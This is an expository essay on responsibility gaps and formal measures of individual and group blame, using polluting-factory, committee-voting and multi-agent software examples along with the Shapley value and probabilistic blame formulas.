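Three plausible claims make it hard to decide whether such gaps exist:

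- The culprit claim: if some agents together could have prevented a harm, at least one of them is to blame for it.
- The power claim: nobody is to blame for a harm that they had no power to prevent.
- The teamwork claim: there are harms that all the agents together could have prevented but none of them had the power to prevent alone.

These claims can't all be true. In the fragile lake, one factory's waste is enough to kill the fish. Suppose A and B choose at the same time and both discharge. Together they could have saved the fish by holding back, so the culprit claim implies that A or B is to blame. But neither could have saved the fish alone, so the power claim implies that neither is to blame.

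The teamwork claim is the hardest of these to give up. Someone might say that real factories have options that the table for the lake leaves out, since A's manager could have telephoned B's. But a call guarantees nothing if B can refuse, so A would still lack the power to prevent the deaths. That leaves the other two claims, and people have rejected them in different ways:

| Response | Claim it rejects | Who is to blame for the fish? |
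|---|---|---|
| Accept the gap | culprit | nobody |
| Blame the group | culprit | the factories as a group, if they are organised enough |
| Blame everyone who contributed and could have stayed out of it | power | A and B |
| Blame whoever created the gap | power | the factory that chose first, if one did |

### Blaming the group

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) takes the case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. An inquiry found that the operating company had been extremely sloppy about safety at every level, yet nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the deaths. If we can blame the company itself, we don't have to treat the sinking as a natural disaster for which no one is to blame.

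List warns that wanting to close a gap in responsibility is not a reason to think that we can. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, in which people are hurt although the pedestrians, the police and the council all behaved reasonably. Nobody is to blame, and the pedestrians are too disorganised for us to blame them as a group. So anyone who wants to blame the ferry company has to show that it is a different kind of group from the pedestrians.

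According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter French, an early defender of corporate responsibility, thought three features distinguish an organisation such as a company from other groups. It has ways of choosing a course of action rationally, it enforces stricter standards of conduct than people generally face, and it gives its members defined roles with certain powers. It also remains the same organisation when its members change.

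On List and Pettit's view, an agent has something like beliefs and goals, and acts on both. List accepts that even a thermostat can meet this standard. To be fit for blame, an agent must also be able to judge its options morally and act on those judgements, have access to the information it needs, and have control over its choice. List sees no reason why a company couldn't meet these conditions if its procedures allowed a moral objection to change what it did.

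A committee's decision can differ from what most of its members want, which is the best reason to treat the decision as the committee's own. Suppose three people decide whether a factory may discharge treated waste. Their rules require them to grant a permit if and only if the waste is harmless to fish and the outfall is far enough from the town's water intake. They vote on those two questions separately, and the majority's answer to each determines the decision.

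| | Harmless to fish? | Far enough away? | Would grant the permit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The committee grants the permit, although two of its three members oppose it. Suppose everyone voted honestly and on good evidence, but the waste then kills the fish. Member 3 was right about the waste. Member 2 was wrong about it but opposed the permit anyway. Only Member 1 wanted to grant the permit, and she had good reasons for both her answers.

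In List's own version, a court has to answer three questions instead of two: whether the defendant did something, whether a contract prohibited it, and whether the contract was valid. Each of the three judges answers "no" to a different question, so every question gets two "yes" votes. The court finds the defendant liable although no judge thinks he is.

The permit committee could vote directly on the permit instead. It would then refuse, even though separate majorities had found that the factory met each of the two requirements, so the committee couldn't justify the refusal by its own rules. List reports that no democratic group can follow the majority on each of several logically connected questions and be sure of staying consistent. To stay consistent, it must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, and List concludes that we can't always divide a group's responsibility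 among its members.

List doesn't think this excuses the people who ran the group, authorised what it did, or designed its procedures. Whoever wrote the permit rules, for instance, could have let a majority of members veto a permit. But List denies that the blame these people deserve must add up to the blame the group deserves.

### Objections from individualists

H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that people are guilty only for conduct they themselves thought wrong, and he called collective responsibility "barbarous". R. S. Downie argued that groups make no moral choices and so can't have moral faults. Jan Narveson holds that only an individual can "literally" bear full responsibility, though he allows that we may blame groups metaphorically.

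Lewis objects to blaming people for what others did, but blaming a company needn't involve that. As David Cooper pointed out in 1968, a club can survive a complete change of membership, so a statement about the club implies nothing about particular members. Penalties are harder to confine to the group. If a court fines the ferry company, its shareholders lose money and some of its crew may lose their jobs, including people who had asked for better safety procedures. Lewis's objection is therefore much stronger against punishing companies than against blaming them.

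French replied to the individualists that some things can be true only of groups, such as having disbanded or passed an amendment. This isn't enough to answer Downie, because only a group can disperse, yet French doesn't think that a crowd or any other loosely organised group is a moral agent. List's reply is better because it makes a group's moral agency depend on how that group works. A company whose board considers a safer plan and rejects it because of its cost has done something very like making a moral choice.

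Deborah Tollefsen argues that our anger at groups is really about the groups, and isn't just misdirected anger at their members. But people also get angry at the weather, so their anger doesn't prove that there is somebody to blame. Matthew Baddorf argues that groups are not appropriate targets of blame because they lack consciousness. List agrees that companies have no experiences, but he thinks they can still deserve blame, although any rights they have depend on the interests of people and perhaps animals.

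Baddorf seems right if blame is supposed to make a wrongdoer suffer guilt, because a company cannot suffer anything. But a well-organised company can respond at least as well as many individuals if blame is supposed to demand an explanation and a change of conduct. It seems reasonable to blame companies in this second sense, though this leaves out part of what we usually mean by blame.

None of this helps with the fragile lake case. Even if A and B are each a company, they share no procedures for making decisions, so together they are not a group agent, and neither are the pedestrians.

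### Blaming everyone who could have stayed out of it

Pettit's conclusion that nobody in a committee may be responsible for its decision is too quick, according to Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. The conditions for responsibility that Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, set out are easier to meet than the power claim allows. A person is responsible for an outcome if:

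1. she can act intentionally and distinguish right from wrong;
2. her act was a cause of the outcome;
3. she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to be a cause of it.

An act counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. In the fragile lake, A's discharge was enough by itself to kill the fish, so it counts as a cause even though B discharged too. A would not have been a cause if it had held back. The same is true of B, so both are responsible for the deaths.

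On this account, for A to be responsible, A must have been able to avoid taking part in the killing, but need not have been able to save the fish. This seems the best way to resolve the conflict between the three claims. It explains why A is responsible if A alone discharges, which the power claim wrongly denies, and it doesn't make blame inescapable. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) combines two similar demands, that where there is no uncertainty, every undesired outcome should leave some individual or group at least partly responsible, and that each individual or group should have a strategy that is sure to avoid responsibility. Blaming whichever factories discharge satisfies both demands in the fragile lake, because either factory can avoid blame by not discharging.

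The account is less convincing for the permit committee. If Member 2 had answered "no" to both questions, a majority would have found the waste harmful, and there would have been no permit. Member 3 could have blocked it in the same way. Braham and van Hees therefore hold that these members had an alternative and that there is no gap, but they take Pettit to assume that voting dishonestly would be unreasonable. If honesty is required, a moral rule excludes the alternative, and the result is what they call a normative void.

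A judge shouldn't lie about what a contract says to get the verdict she prefers, but Member 2 could honestly tell the others that they are about to grant a permit that most of them oppose. If she foresaw this and kept quiet, she is at least partly to blame. If all three found out only when the secretary added up the votes, it's harder to blame any of them, and whoever designed the procedure may be at fault.

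How often strategic voting can close a gap depends on the decision rule. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte study committees that vote on criteria and derive a decision from the answers. They prove that gaps cannot arise if the rule is monotonic, which means roughly that an extra "yes" on a criterion can never turn the decision from "yes" to "no". The permit rule has this property, so a member who opposes the permit always knows that voting "no" is safer. If the rule instead gives a "yes" only when exactly one of two criteria holds, she may be unable to tell which vote is safer.

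Some responsibility gaps remain outside committees. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or Café Central. They go to different places. Each helped to cause the failure, but neither had an option with a lower chance of causing it, so neither is responsible. Braham and van Hees also cite a more serious case, a sharecropping arrangement in India where a similar coordination problem has apparently helped to keep people poor.

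In such cases we may have to choose between leaving a gap and blaming people for something they couldn't avoid. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) raises this choice for an agent whose actions have opposite effects depending on whether an ice age is coming. We can hold the agent responsible in every case, which prevents gaps, or in none, which lets the agent escape responsibility. We face the same choice if we treat the friends' two meeting places alike. A standing rule such as "if in doubt, go to the station" avoids it, because anyone who breaks the rule is at fault and could have avoided blame by following it.

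### Splitting responsibility

Even when each part of an outcome has someone responsible for it, different people may be responsible for different parts. Suppose a hiring committee can appoint Alice, Ben or Charlie. Alice and Ben are social choice theorists, who study methods of group decision, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chairman breaks the tie in favour of Ben.

Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, a member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, because voting for Charlie would have made that less likely, but she isn't responsible for the appointment of a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment of a man but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chairman is responsible for everything about the result. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation.

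Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure can exclude both gaps and fragmentation only if one person can force any outcome they like. They would rather accept fragmentation than gaps or such a dictator. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it treats any set of possible outcomes as a feature for which someone should be responsible, including features nobody cares about, such as whether the successful candidate is bald. Braham and van Hees reply that their proof doesn't need every such feature, so they doubt that all the gaps will be harmless. They leave open which features the proof needs.

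Under fragmentation, people can also be responsible for outcomes they did not want. In the American presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together received more votes than he did in each state. Nader's voters could have made Bush's victory less likely by voting for Gore, so Braham and van Hees hold them responsible for that victory. A Nader voter might object that few people were more opposed to Bush winning than she was.

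### Good reasons for false beliefs

Duijf (2018), in *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation*, thinks we should first ask how the agents should have reasoned. Each agent may properly ask "What should I do?" in a competitive situation, but in a cooperative one, each should ask what the group should do and then how to help it do that.

Duijf argues that competition never produces a gap, which for him requires that a group is to blame but none of its members is. If people were entitled to look after themselves, there was no group to blame, and if they should have been cooperating, those who looked after themselves are to blame. His argument still allows for a harm for which nobody is to blame, which he would call a tragedy instead of a gap. Such a harm is still a problem for anyone who holds the culprit claim.

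Gaps can also arise when people cooperate, because they may be reasonably mistaken about the world or about one another. In the permit committee, for example, Members 1 and 2 made a mistake about the world when they judged the waste harmless. On Duijf's approach, we should blame them unless their belief was justified. Duijf suggests that a committee of experts is therefore more likely to produce a gap than one of laypeople, since experts usually have better grounds for their mistakes. This seems right about the experts, but laypeople who rely on a reputable laboratory's report may have a good excuse too.

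Blame is harder to assign when people wrongly predict what each other will do. Two footballers, Clarice and Devin, can score if Clarice passes to the side Devin runs to. They have no time to talk, and both sides are equally good. She passes left and he runs right. Each can complain that the other should have guessed correctly, and neither complaint is stronger. But if players in their league usually went right in such situations, Clarice would be at fault.

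Duijf concludes that gaps depend on false but justified beliefs. Whether a gap exists therefore depends largely on how carefully people had to check their beliefs, and Duijf suggests that the risk of a gap might be a reason to expect more careful checking. If so, an OpenAI team that knew about the message board could be at fault for not asking what other teams had seen, even if its own part of the evidence looked harmless.

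### Blaming someone for the gap

Jiang and Naumov also apply their strict test of power to the gap itself. Suppose the factories on the fragile lake take turns, and B sees what A has done before choosing. If A discharges, neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish lived, but A could have guaranteed that there was no gap, because if A had held back and the fish had still died, B would have been responsible.

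| A | B | Fish | Responsible for the deaths | Responsible for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | live | – | – |
| holds back | discharges | die | B | – |
| discharges | holds back | die | nobody | A |
| discharges | discharges | die | nobody | A |

Jiang and Naumov call A second-order responsible. Number the agents in the order in which they choose, and let *a* again be the actual profile and *H* the set of harmful ones. Agent *i* is first-order responsible if *a* is in *H* and there is an action *b*ᵢ such that, whatever the later agents do,

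(*a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *b*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ₊₁, …, *b*ₙ) is not in *H*.

Let *G* be the set of profiles in *H* for which nobody is first-order responsible. Second-order responsibility is defined in the same way as first-order responsibility, but with *G* in place of *H*. In the table, *G* consists of the two profiles in which A discharges. A is second-order responsible because, if A had held back, neither of B's choices would have led to a profile in *G*. B is not, because once A has discharged, both of B's choices lead to a profile in *G*.

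Jiang and Naumov compare A with a conference chair who organises reviews. A reviewer who fails to read an assigned paper is responsible for that failure, but if nobody was assigned to read the paper, the chair is responsible for that.

With three factories that can each kill the fish alone, there may be a gap at the second order too. Suppose A, B and C choose in that order, and A discharges. Nobody could have guaranteed either that the fish lived or that, if they died, someone would be first-order responsible. But if A had held back, someone would have been responsible at the first or second order for any deaths, so A is third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each choose once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is responsible at order *n* or lower.

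Sometimes fewer orders are enough. For example, three factories need only two orders if 15 kg of waste kills the fish, A has 20 kg, and B and C have 10 kg each. It is hard to calculate in advance how many orders a procedure needs. Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether somebody is always responsible at order *d* or lower is a Π₂𝑑₊₁-complete problem. A problem in the class Πₖ is to decide whether a statement with *k* alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", starting with "for every", is true. With *d* = 1 there are three blocks: for every harmful profile, there is an agent with an action that, for every later choice by the others, prevents the harm. Each further order adds two blocks. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. A computer can easily check a few factories, but no quick method is known for large procedures in general.

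The proposal identifies responsible individuals where blaming a group would not. Suppose that A holds back, B discharges and then C discharges. B and C together could have saved the fish, so a theory of group responsibility blames them both, and each can blame the other. Jiang and Naumov hold only B responsible, because C would have been responsible for any deaths if B had held back.

It doesn't resolve the original conflict, because the factories in that case chose at the same time. If A had held back, B might still have discharged, and B could not have guaranteed that the fish lived. So neither factory could have ruled out a gap, and the same is true at every higher order. Jiang and Naumov define higher-order responsibility only for agents who take turns.

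Even when the factories take turns, the proposal gives a strange reason for blaming A, namely that A failed to ensure that someone else would be answerable. If A discharges and B holds back, A has killed the fish, and most people would blame A mainly for that. Higher-order responsibility is more convincing for people like the conference chair, whose job is to make sure that somebody is in charge.

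### Chains of software agents

A similar problem arises for the law when software agents from different firms work together. Suppose a factory's agent asks a laboratory's agent whether some waste is safe. The laboratory's agent takes a reading from a third firm's monitoring service, rounds it down as its instructions allow, and answers that the waste is safe. The factory's agent then opens a valve to release the waste, which kills fish. Each system may have worked as its maker intended, and the danger came from combining them.

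Two familiar legal rules fit this case badly. A principal is often liable for what an agent does on its behalf, and a manufacturer is often liable for a defective product. Both rules are easiest to apply when a single system caused the damage and a single party made it or had it act on their behalf. Here the factory had no control over the laboratory's agent, the laboratory may not have known how the agent's answer would be used, and no single product was clearly defective.

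California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with part of the problem. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The factory's owner therefore can't escape liability by blaming the software. But defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that others were at fault. In a chain of firms, each can use these arguments to blame the next.

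The angler who lost his living may still be able to recover his losses, because the law can require a firm to pay even if it did nothing blameworthy. Finding someone at fault is harder. A rule could give the firm that connects the systems a role like the conference chair's, making it responsible for ensuring that somebody is able, and obliged, to stop a dangerous discharge. List makes a related proposal, under which powerful organisations would be licensed to operate only if their procedures made them fit to be blamed. Both ideas need an identifiable party to regulate. If the agents find one another and form the chain without any firm planning it, the rule would have to apply to each firm that allows its agent to join.

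## Measuring the blame of individuals and coalitions

If a court orders two firms to pay for the same dead fish, it has to decide how much each one owes. People face a similar question when they judge that one firm morally deserves more blame than the other. Logicians and computer scientists have proposed exact definitions for such judgements. Some definitions identify the agents and coalitions that are to blame, while others give each agent a number from 0 to 1.

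Three cases show how much the definitions disagree:

- Both factories discharge into the robust lake, where the fish die only if both do.
- Both factories discharge into the fragile lake, where one load is enough.
- Only A discharges into the fragile lake.

To begin with, suppose that holding back costs nothing and that each factory correctly predicts what the other will do.

### Blame as the power to prevent

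Naumov and Tao call a coalition blamable for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it. This is the test for the power to prevent, applied to any set of agents. Let *a* again be the actual profile and *H* the set of harmful ones. Coalition *C* is blamable for the harm if *a* is in *H* and there is a list *x* of actions, one for each member of *C*, such that for every list *y* of actions for everyone else:

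(*x*, *y*) is not in *H*.

In the robust lake, either factory could have saved the fish, so A, B, and the pair are each blamable. When both factories discharge into the fragile lake, only the pair is blamable.

The result is the same when A alone discharges into the fragile lake. A still had no strategy that guaranteed the fish would live. Only A and B together had one, and B did nothing wrong.

B's good conduct can't remove B from the pair, because under this definition blame doesn't depend on anyone's conduct once the harm has occurred. Under the logic's Fairness axiom, a coalition that is blamable for an outcome in one play of the game is blamable in every play in which that outcome occurs.

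Another axiom, Joint Responsibility, shows why B is included. The logic covers statements about what agents do as well as about outcomes, so A is blamable for the fact that A discharged, and B would have been blamable for its own discharge if it had discharged. Suppose two coalitions with no members in common could each be blamable for a different statement, perhaps in different plays. By the axiom, if at least one of the statements is true, the two coalitions together are blamable for the fact that at least one is true. In the fragile lake, "A discharged or B discharged" is true exactly when the fish die. So only A and B together are to blame for the deaths, even though A alone is to blame for its discharge.

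Blaming only the smallest coalition that could have prevented the harm would not exclude B. In the robust lake, this rule would stop us from blaming A together with the angler, because A could have saved the fish without him. In the fragile lake, however, the pair is already the smallest coalition that could have guaranteed the fish's survival. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, decline to adopt the rule and appeal to ordinary usage, in which people blame millennials for the decline of American cheese without implying that every millennial dislikes it. Cao and Naumov (2019), in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, accept that someone may question blaming a large group for what part of it did. We can use the logic to identify who together had enough power to prevent the harm, but to blame particular members we also have to look at what they did.

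*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* also requires that a blamable coalition knew which strategy would work. Suppose a lorry with failed brakes is approaching a junction. The driver of a car can see that it isn't slowing down, but she doesn't know its exact speed. If the lorry is going slowly, she can avoid it by accelerating, and if it is going fast, by slowing down. She guesses wrong and they collide. She isn't blamable, because she didn't know which strategy would have worked. A self-driving car that received the lorry's speed by radio and still chose the wrong action would be blamable.

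In the formula, the actions *x* must now prevent the harm in every situation that the coalition can't distinguish from the real one. A coalition's knowledge is whatever its members could work out by pooling what they know. Suppose closing the right one of two sluices would save the fish. One manager knows which way the current is flowing, and the other knows where the fish are. Together they know enough to choose the right sluice, so they are blamable as a pair under the definition. But if neither had reason to think the other's information mattered, neither seems to be at fault.

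### How close an act is to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by how much would have to change before an agent's act became decisive. If the act is a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for the outcome to depend on the act. If the act isn't a cause, the degree is 0.

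Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. If one voter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won. If five of the others had switched instead, the vote would have been 6 to 5, and her vote would have been decisive. So *k* is 5, and her degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote is 6 to 5, each member of the majority is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1, while the losing voters have a degree of 0.

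When both factories discharge into the robust lake, each is decisive and has a degree of 1. When both discharge into the fragile lake, each would become decisive if the other's act changed, so each has a degree of 1/2. When only A discharges into the fragile lake, A has a degree of 1 and B has a degree of 0. This measure fits common sense better than the coalition logic does, because it distinguishes the factory that poisoned the lake from the one that didn't.

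The calculation for the fragile lake depends on an older test for causation than the one described earlier for harm. The older test allows some other variables to be changed from their actual values, so each discharge counts as a cause by itself, not only the two together.

The sum of these degrees varies from case to case. It is 2 for the two factories on the robust lake and 11/6 for the eleven voters. If a hundred fishermen all overfish when ten would be enough to wipe out the fish, each man's degree is 1/91, because 90 of the others would have to stop before his act was decisive.

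This makes the measure useful to engineers. If three components can each do a job and all three do it, each has a degree of 1/3. The system can then survive the failure of any two. A component with a degree of 1 is a weak point. In ethics this is awkward, because each polluter's degree falls as more polluters join in. A factory owner could lower his degree by persuading others to discharge too, although this seems to make him more to blame.

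The measure also counts changes without regard to their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes two voters who support the winner, one with a single vote and the other with 1,000. If the larger voter could have split his votes evenly between the candidates, that one change would have made the single vote decisive, so the smaller voter has a degree of 1/2. The same problem arises when 15 kg of pollutant is enough to kill the fish in a river, and factory A discharges 20 kg while factory B discharges 1 kg. If A could have discharged 14.5 kg instead, B's kilogram would have been decisive, so B has a degree of 1/2 for 1 of the 21 kg discharged.

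Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should expect her act to have, given what she believes beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. We can also measure blame by the beliefs an agent ought to have had. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented dangers has no blame relative to his actual beliefs, but a good deal relative to the beliefs he would have had if he had checked.

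Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the merits of the alternatives out of their definition of blame. They say that President Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether he acted wrongly, we would have to know what else he could have done and what would have happened then.

### Chance and cost

Blame usually depends on how much an agent could have reduced the chance of a harm and on what this would have cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, combine the two. Suppose the agent did *a* and could have done *b*. Let δ be the amount by which *a* made the harm more likely:

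δ = max(0, P(harm if *a*) − P(harm if *b*))

Let *c*(*a*) and *c*(*b*) be the costs of the two acts, and let *N* be a number larger than the cost of any available act. The degree of blameworthiness for doing *a* rather than *b* is:

δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*b*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

If the agent had several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest result. A larger *N* gives less weight to cost, and someone has to choose *N* for each situation.

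Suppose A discharges into the fragile lake, believing there is a 30% chance that B will too. The fish are certain to die if A discharges and have a 30% chance of dying if A holds back, so δ is 0.7. If holding back costs 1 and *N* is 10, A's degree of blameworthiness is 0.7 × 9/10 = 0.63.

A high cost can also remove almost all blame. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost is so high that Bob's degree of blame can be close to 0.

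The formula applies to one outcome at a time. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will have only a 20% chance of dying. Leaving costs aside, if he does nothing, his degree of blame is 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

If we again ignore costs and assume that the factories predict each other correctly, the degrees of blame in the three lake cases match the results of the difference-making test. Each factory on the robust lake has a degree of 1. When both discharge into the fragile lake, each has a degree of 0, because the fish would have died anyway. When A alone discharges there, A has a degree of 1 and B has a degree of 0.

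When a factory is unsure about the other, the results differ from those of Chockler and Halpern. If A thinks B will discharge with probability *p*, the two measures give A the following degrees of blame for discharging:

| | Chockler and Halpern | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner |
|---|---|---|
| Robust lake | *p* | *p* |
| Fragile lake | 1 − *p*/2 | 1 − *p* |

As A becomes certain that B will discharge into the fragile lake, A's blame falls to 1/2 under the first measure and to 0 under the second.

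The second measure therefore assigns almost no blame in a commons, where many people share a resource. A fisherman's overfishing raises the chance of collapse only by the probability that exactly nine others overfish. If each of the other 99 has an independent 20% chance of overfishing, this increase is about 0.0017. If he is nearly certain that they all will, it is practically zero. All hundred men may make the same calculation, so the measure assigns hardly any blame for a disaster they could have avoided together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting and suggest treating the fishermen as one agent, whose degree of blameworthiness would be close to 1. They leave open how to divide this blame among the men.

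Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are more comfortable with a similar result for one person. In a case from Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. If Jones had not done so, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If it is certain that Black would have succeeded, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0. They defend this result by pointing out that such certainty is unrealistic, and that any doubt about whether Black would have succeeded gives Jones a positive degree of blameworthiness. But it would be odd for a murderer's blame to shrink because someone else was standing by to make sure the murder happened.

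They can still criticise Jones, because they treat moral responsibility as a combination of causation, blameworthiness and intention. Jones caused the death and intended it. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if he would not have done the act unless it affected that outcome. A factory that discharges waste to save money would have done so even if the fish were certain to survive, so it didn't intend to kill them.

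How we measure the sacrifice also matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count the extra sacrifice that the better act requires, while Cao and Naumov extend the coalition logic with a limit on the total sacrifice. For them, a coalition is blamable to degree *s* if it could have prevented the harm with a sacrifice of no more than *s*, so a smaller *s* means greater blame.

Cao and Naumov discuss a case from the Chinese city of Foshan, where a van ran over a two-year-old girl in 2011. Eighteen people passed by before somebody helped her, and she later died. Suppose one of the passers-by was on his way to spend ¥1,000 on a wheelchair for his ill child and could have spent it on the girl's medical bill instead. Helping would have cost him nothing extra, because he was going to spend the money anyway. But he would have had to give up the wheelchair, so Cao and Naumov think the full ¥1,000 is probably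 the better measure of the cost of helping. They think the extra cost makes more sense for a company that skimps on safety. It might be simpler to use the extra cost in both cases and count the loss of the wheelchair as part of it.

### Sharing out a group's blame

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern begin with the blame of groups. They measure how much a group could have reduced the chance of the harm by coordinating, then lower the result according to the cost of doing so. The formula has the same form as the one for individuals, but δ now compares the chance of harm as things stood with the chance after an attempt to coordinate. The cost includes both the attempt itself, such as installing sensors to monitor catches or lobbying for legal limits, and the actions the members would then take.

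A group of fishermen has a great deal of blame if a cheap system of fines would have worked, but it may have almost none if no two of them speak the same language, because coordination may then be too difficult. A larger group is at least as blameworthy as any smaller group within it, because the larger group could always let the smaller one act.

To divide the blame among the members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games for sharing out gains or costs. We imagine the agents joining a group one at a time and note how much each adds to the group's blame on joining. An agent's share is the average of what it adds over every possible order. Let *g*(*G*) be the blame of group *G*, |*G*| its size and *n* the number of agents. The share of agent *j* is the sum, over every group *G* that contains *j*, of:

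((|*G*| − 1)! (*n* − |*G*|)! / *n*!) × (*g*(*G*) − *g*(*G* without *j*))

With two agents there are only two orders, so A's share is:

½ × *g*(A) + ½ × (*g*(A and B) − *g*(B))

When both factories discharge into the robust lake, either could have saved the fish alone, so *g*(A), *g*(B) and *g*(A and B) are all 1. Whichever factory joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the blame. When both discharge into the fragile lake, *g*(A) and *g*(B) are 0 and *g*(A and B) is 1. Only the factory that joins second adds 1, but each still gets half the blame. When A alone discharges into the fragile lake and we hold B's restraint fixed, *g*(A) is 1 and *g*(B) is 0. A adds 1 in both orders, so it gets all the blame.

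The following table shows the results without costs and with correct predictions.

| | Robust lake, both discharge | Fragile lake, both discharge | Fragile lake, only A discharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naumov and Tao | A, B and the pair are blamable | only the pair is blamable | only the pair is blamable |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 each | ½ each | A: 1, B: 0 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | 1 each | 0 each | A: 1, B: 0 |
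| Friedenberg and Halpern | ½ each | ½ each | A: 1, B: 0 |

Friedenberg and Halpern also consider a committee of seven that needs at least four yes votes to pass a bill everyone agrees is best. Five members voted no, so the bill failed. Member 1 thought each of the others was 60% likely to vote yes. She also believed that any *n* members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5*n* percentage points, at a cost of 100*n*. Changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000.

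If all seven had applied pressure, each of the other six would have been 95% likely to vote yes. This would have raised the chance of the bill passing by about 0.453, even if Member 1 still voted no. Deducting the cost of the pressure leaves the committee with blame of 0.390, of which her share is 0.073. The other members in the table differ from her only as described.

| Member | How she differs from Member 1 | Committee's blame | Her share |
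|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her vote would have cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | thought pressure would be less effective | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 5 | thought the others were only 40% likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 3's share is slightly larger than Member 1's even though the committee's blame is smaller. If pressure is less effective, her own vote matters more. Member 6 voted yes but still gets a little blame, presumably because she could have put pressure on the others. Each row uses a different member's beliefs, so the shares in the last column don't add up to the blame of any one committee.

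### Whether equal shares are a fault

The Shapley value assigns each factory 1/2 in both lakes, although each had more power in the robust lake. Someone might reasonably think that a factory that could have prevented the whole disaster deserves more blame than one that could not. Chockler and Halpern's measure is consistent with this view, assigning each factory 1 in the robust lake and 1/2 in the fragile one.

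Another method of division would not remove the problem. Friedenberg and Halpern require that the members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group, which they call Efficiency, and that renaming the agents make no difference. In each lake, the factories are in the same position and the total blame is 1, so any method that meets these two conditions gives each factory a half. Only the Shapley value meets both these conditions and a third, which deals with agents who add more to groups in one scenario than in another.

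The objection must therefore be to Efficiency. The condition makes sense for dividing a bill. If it costs £10,000 to restock the lake, the factories should pay £10,000 between them, and £5,000 each seems fair for either lake. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to legal cases in which the damage each party did depended on what earlier parties had done. The results seemed to match some earlier court decisions.

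Efficiency is much less plausible for moral blame. If two people plan a murder and carry it out together, each can be fully to blame. The philosopher David Cooper compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew, which comes from the combination and can't be divided among the ingredients. The law sometimes allows a victim to recover the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, who can then try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that the law is considering more than blame here, such as the possibility that one wrongdoer can't pay. This is a fair reply about the law, but it doesn't show that blame comes in a fixed amount.

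Once costs are included, the factories' blame differs between the two lakes. Suppose that holding back costs each factory 1, reaching an agreement costs 2 and *N* is 10. In the robust lake, one factory can save the fish by holding back, at a cost of 1, so the blame is 0.9 for each factory alone and for the pair, and each factory's share is 0.45. In the fragile lake, the factories must reach an agreement and both hold back, at a total cost of 4, so the pair's blame is 0.6 and each factory's share is 0.3.

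This lowers the blame in the right lake, but not for a good enough reason. If the factories cannot reach an agreement, their blame for the fragile lake falls to 0, and nobody is to blame for the fish. That would be reasonable for Whiff and Poof, the two men with buttons, because either would have made things worse by pushing his button alone. But a factory needs no agreement to keep its own waste out of a lake, so although the difficulty of coordinating can excuse it for failing to save the fish, it can't excuse it for helping to kill them. Horty's logic requires each factory to hold back because, apart from the cost of cartage, doing so could never have made things worse.

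### Vehicles on a slippery road

In multi-agent systems, actions often have uncertain effects, and designers may want agents to consider their responsibility before acting. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, define a measure of causal responsibility for such systems. In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in the snow and will crash unless at least one stops. Vehicle 1 has a 20% chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and Vehicle 2 has a 60% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash.

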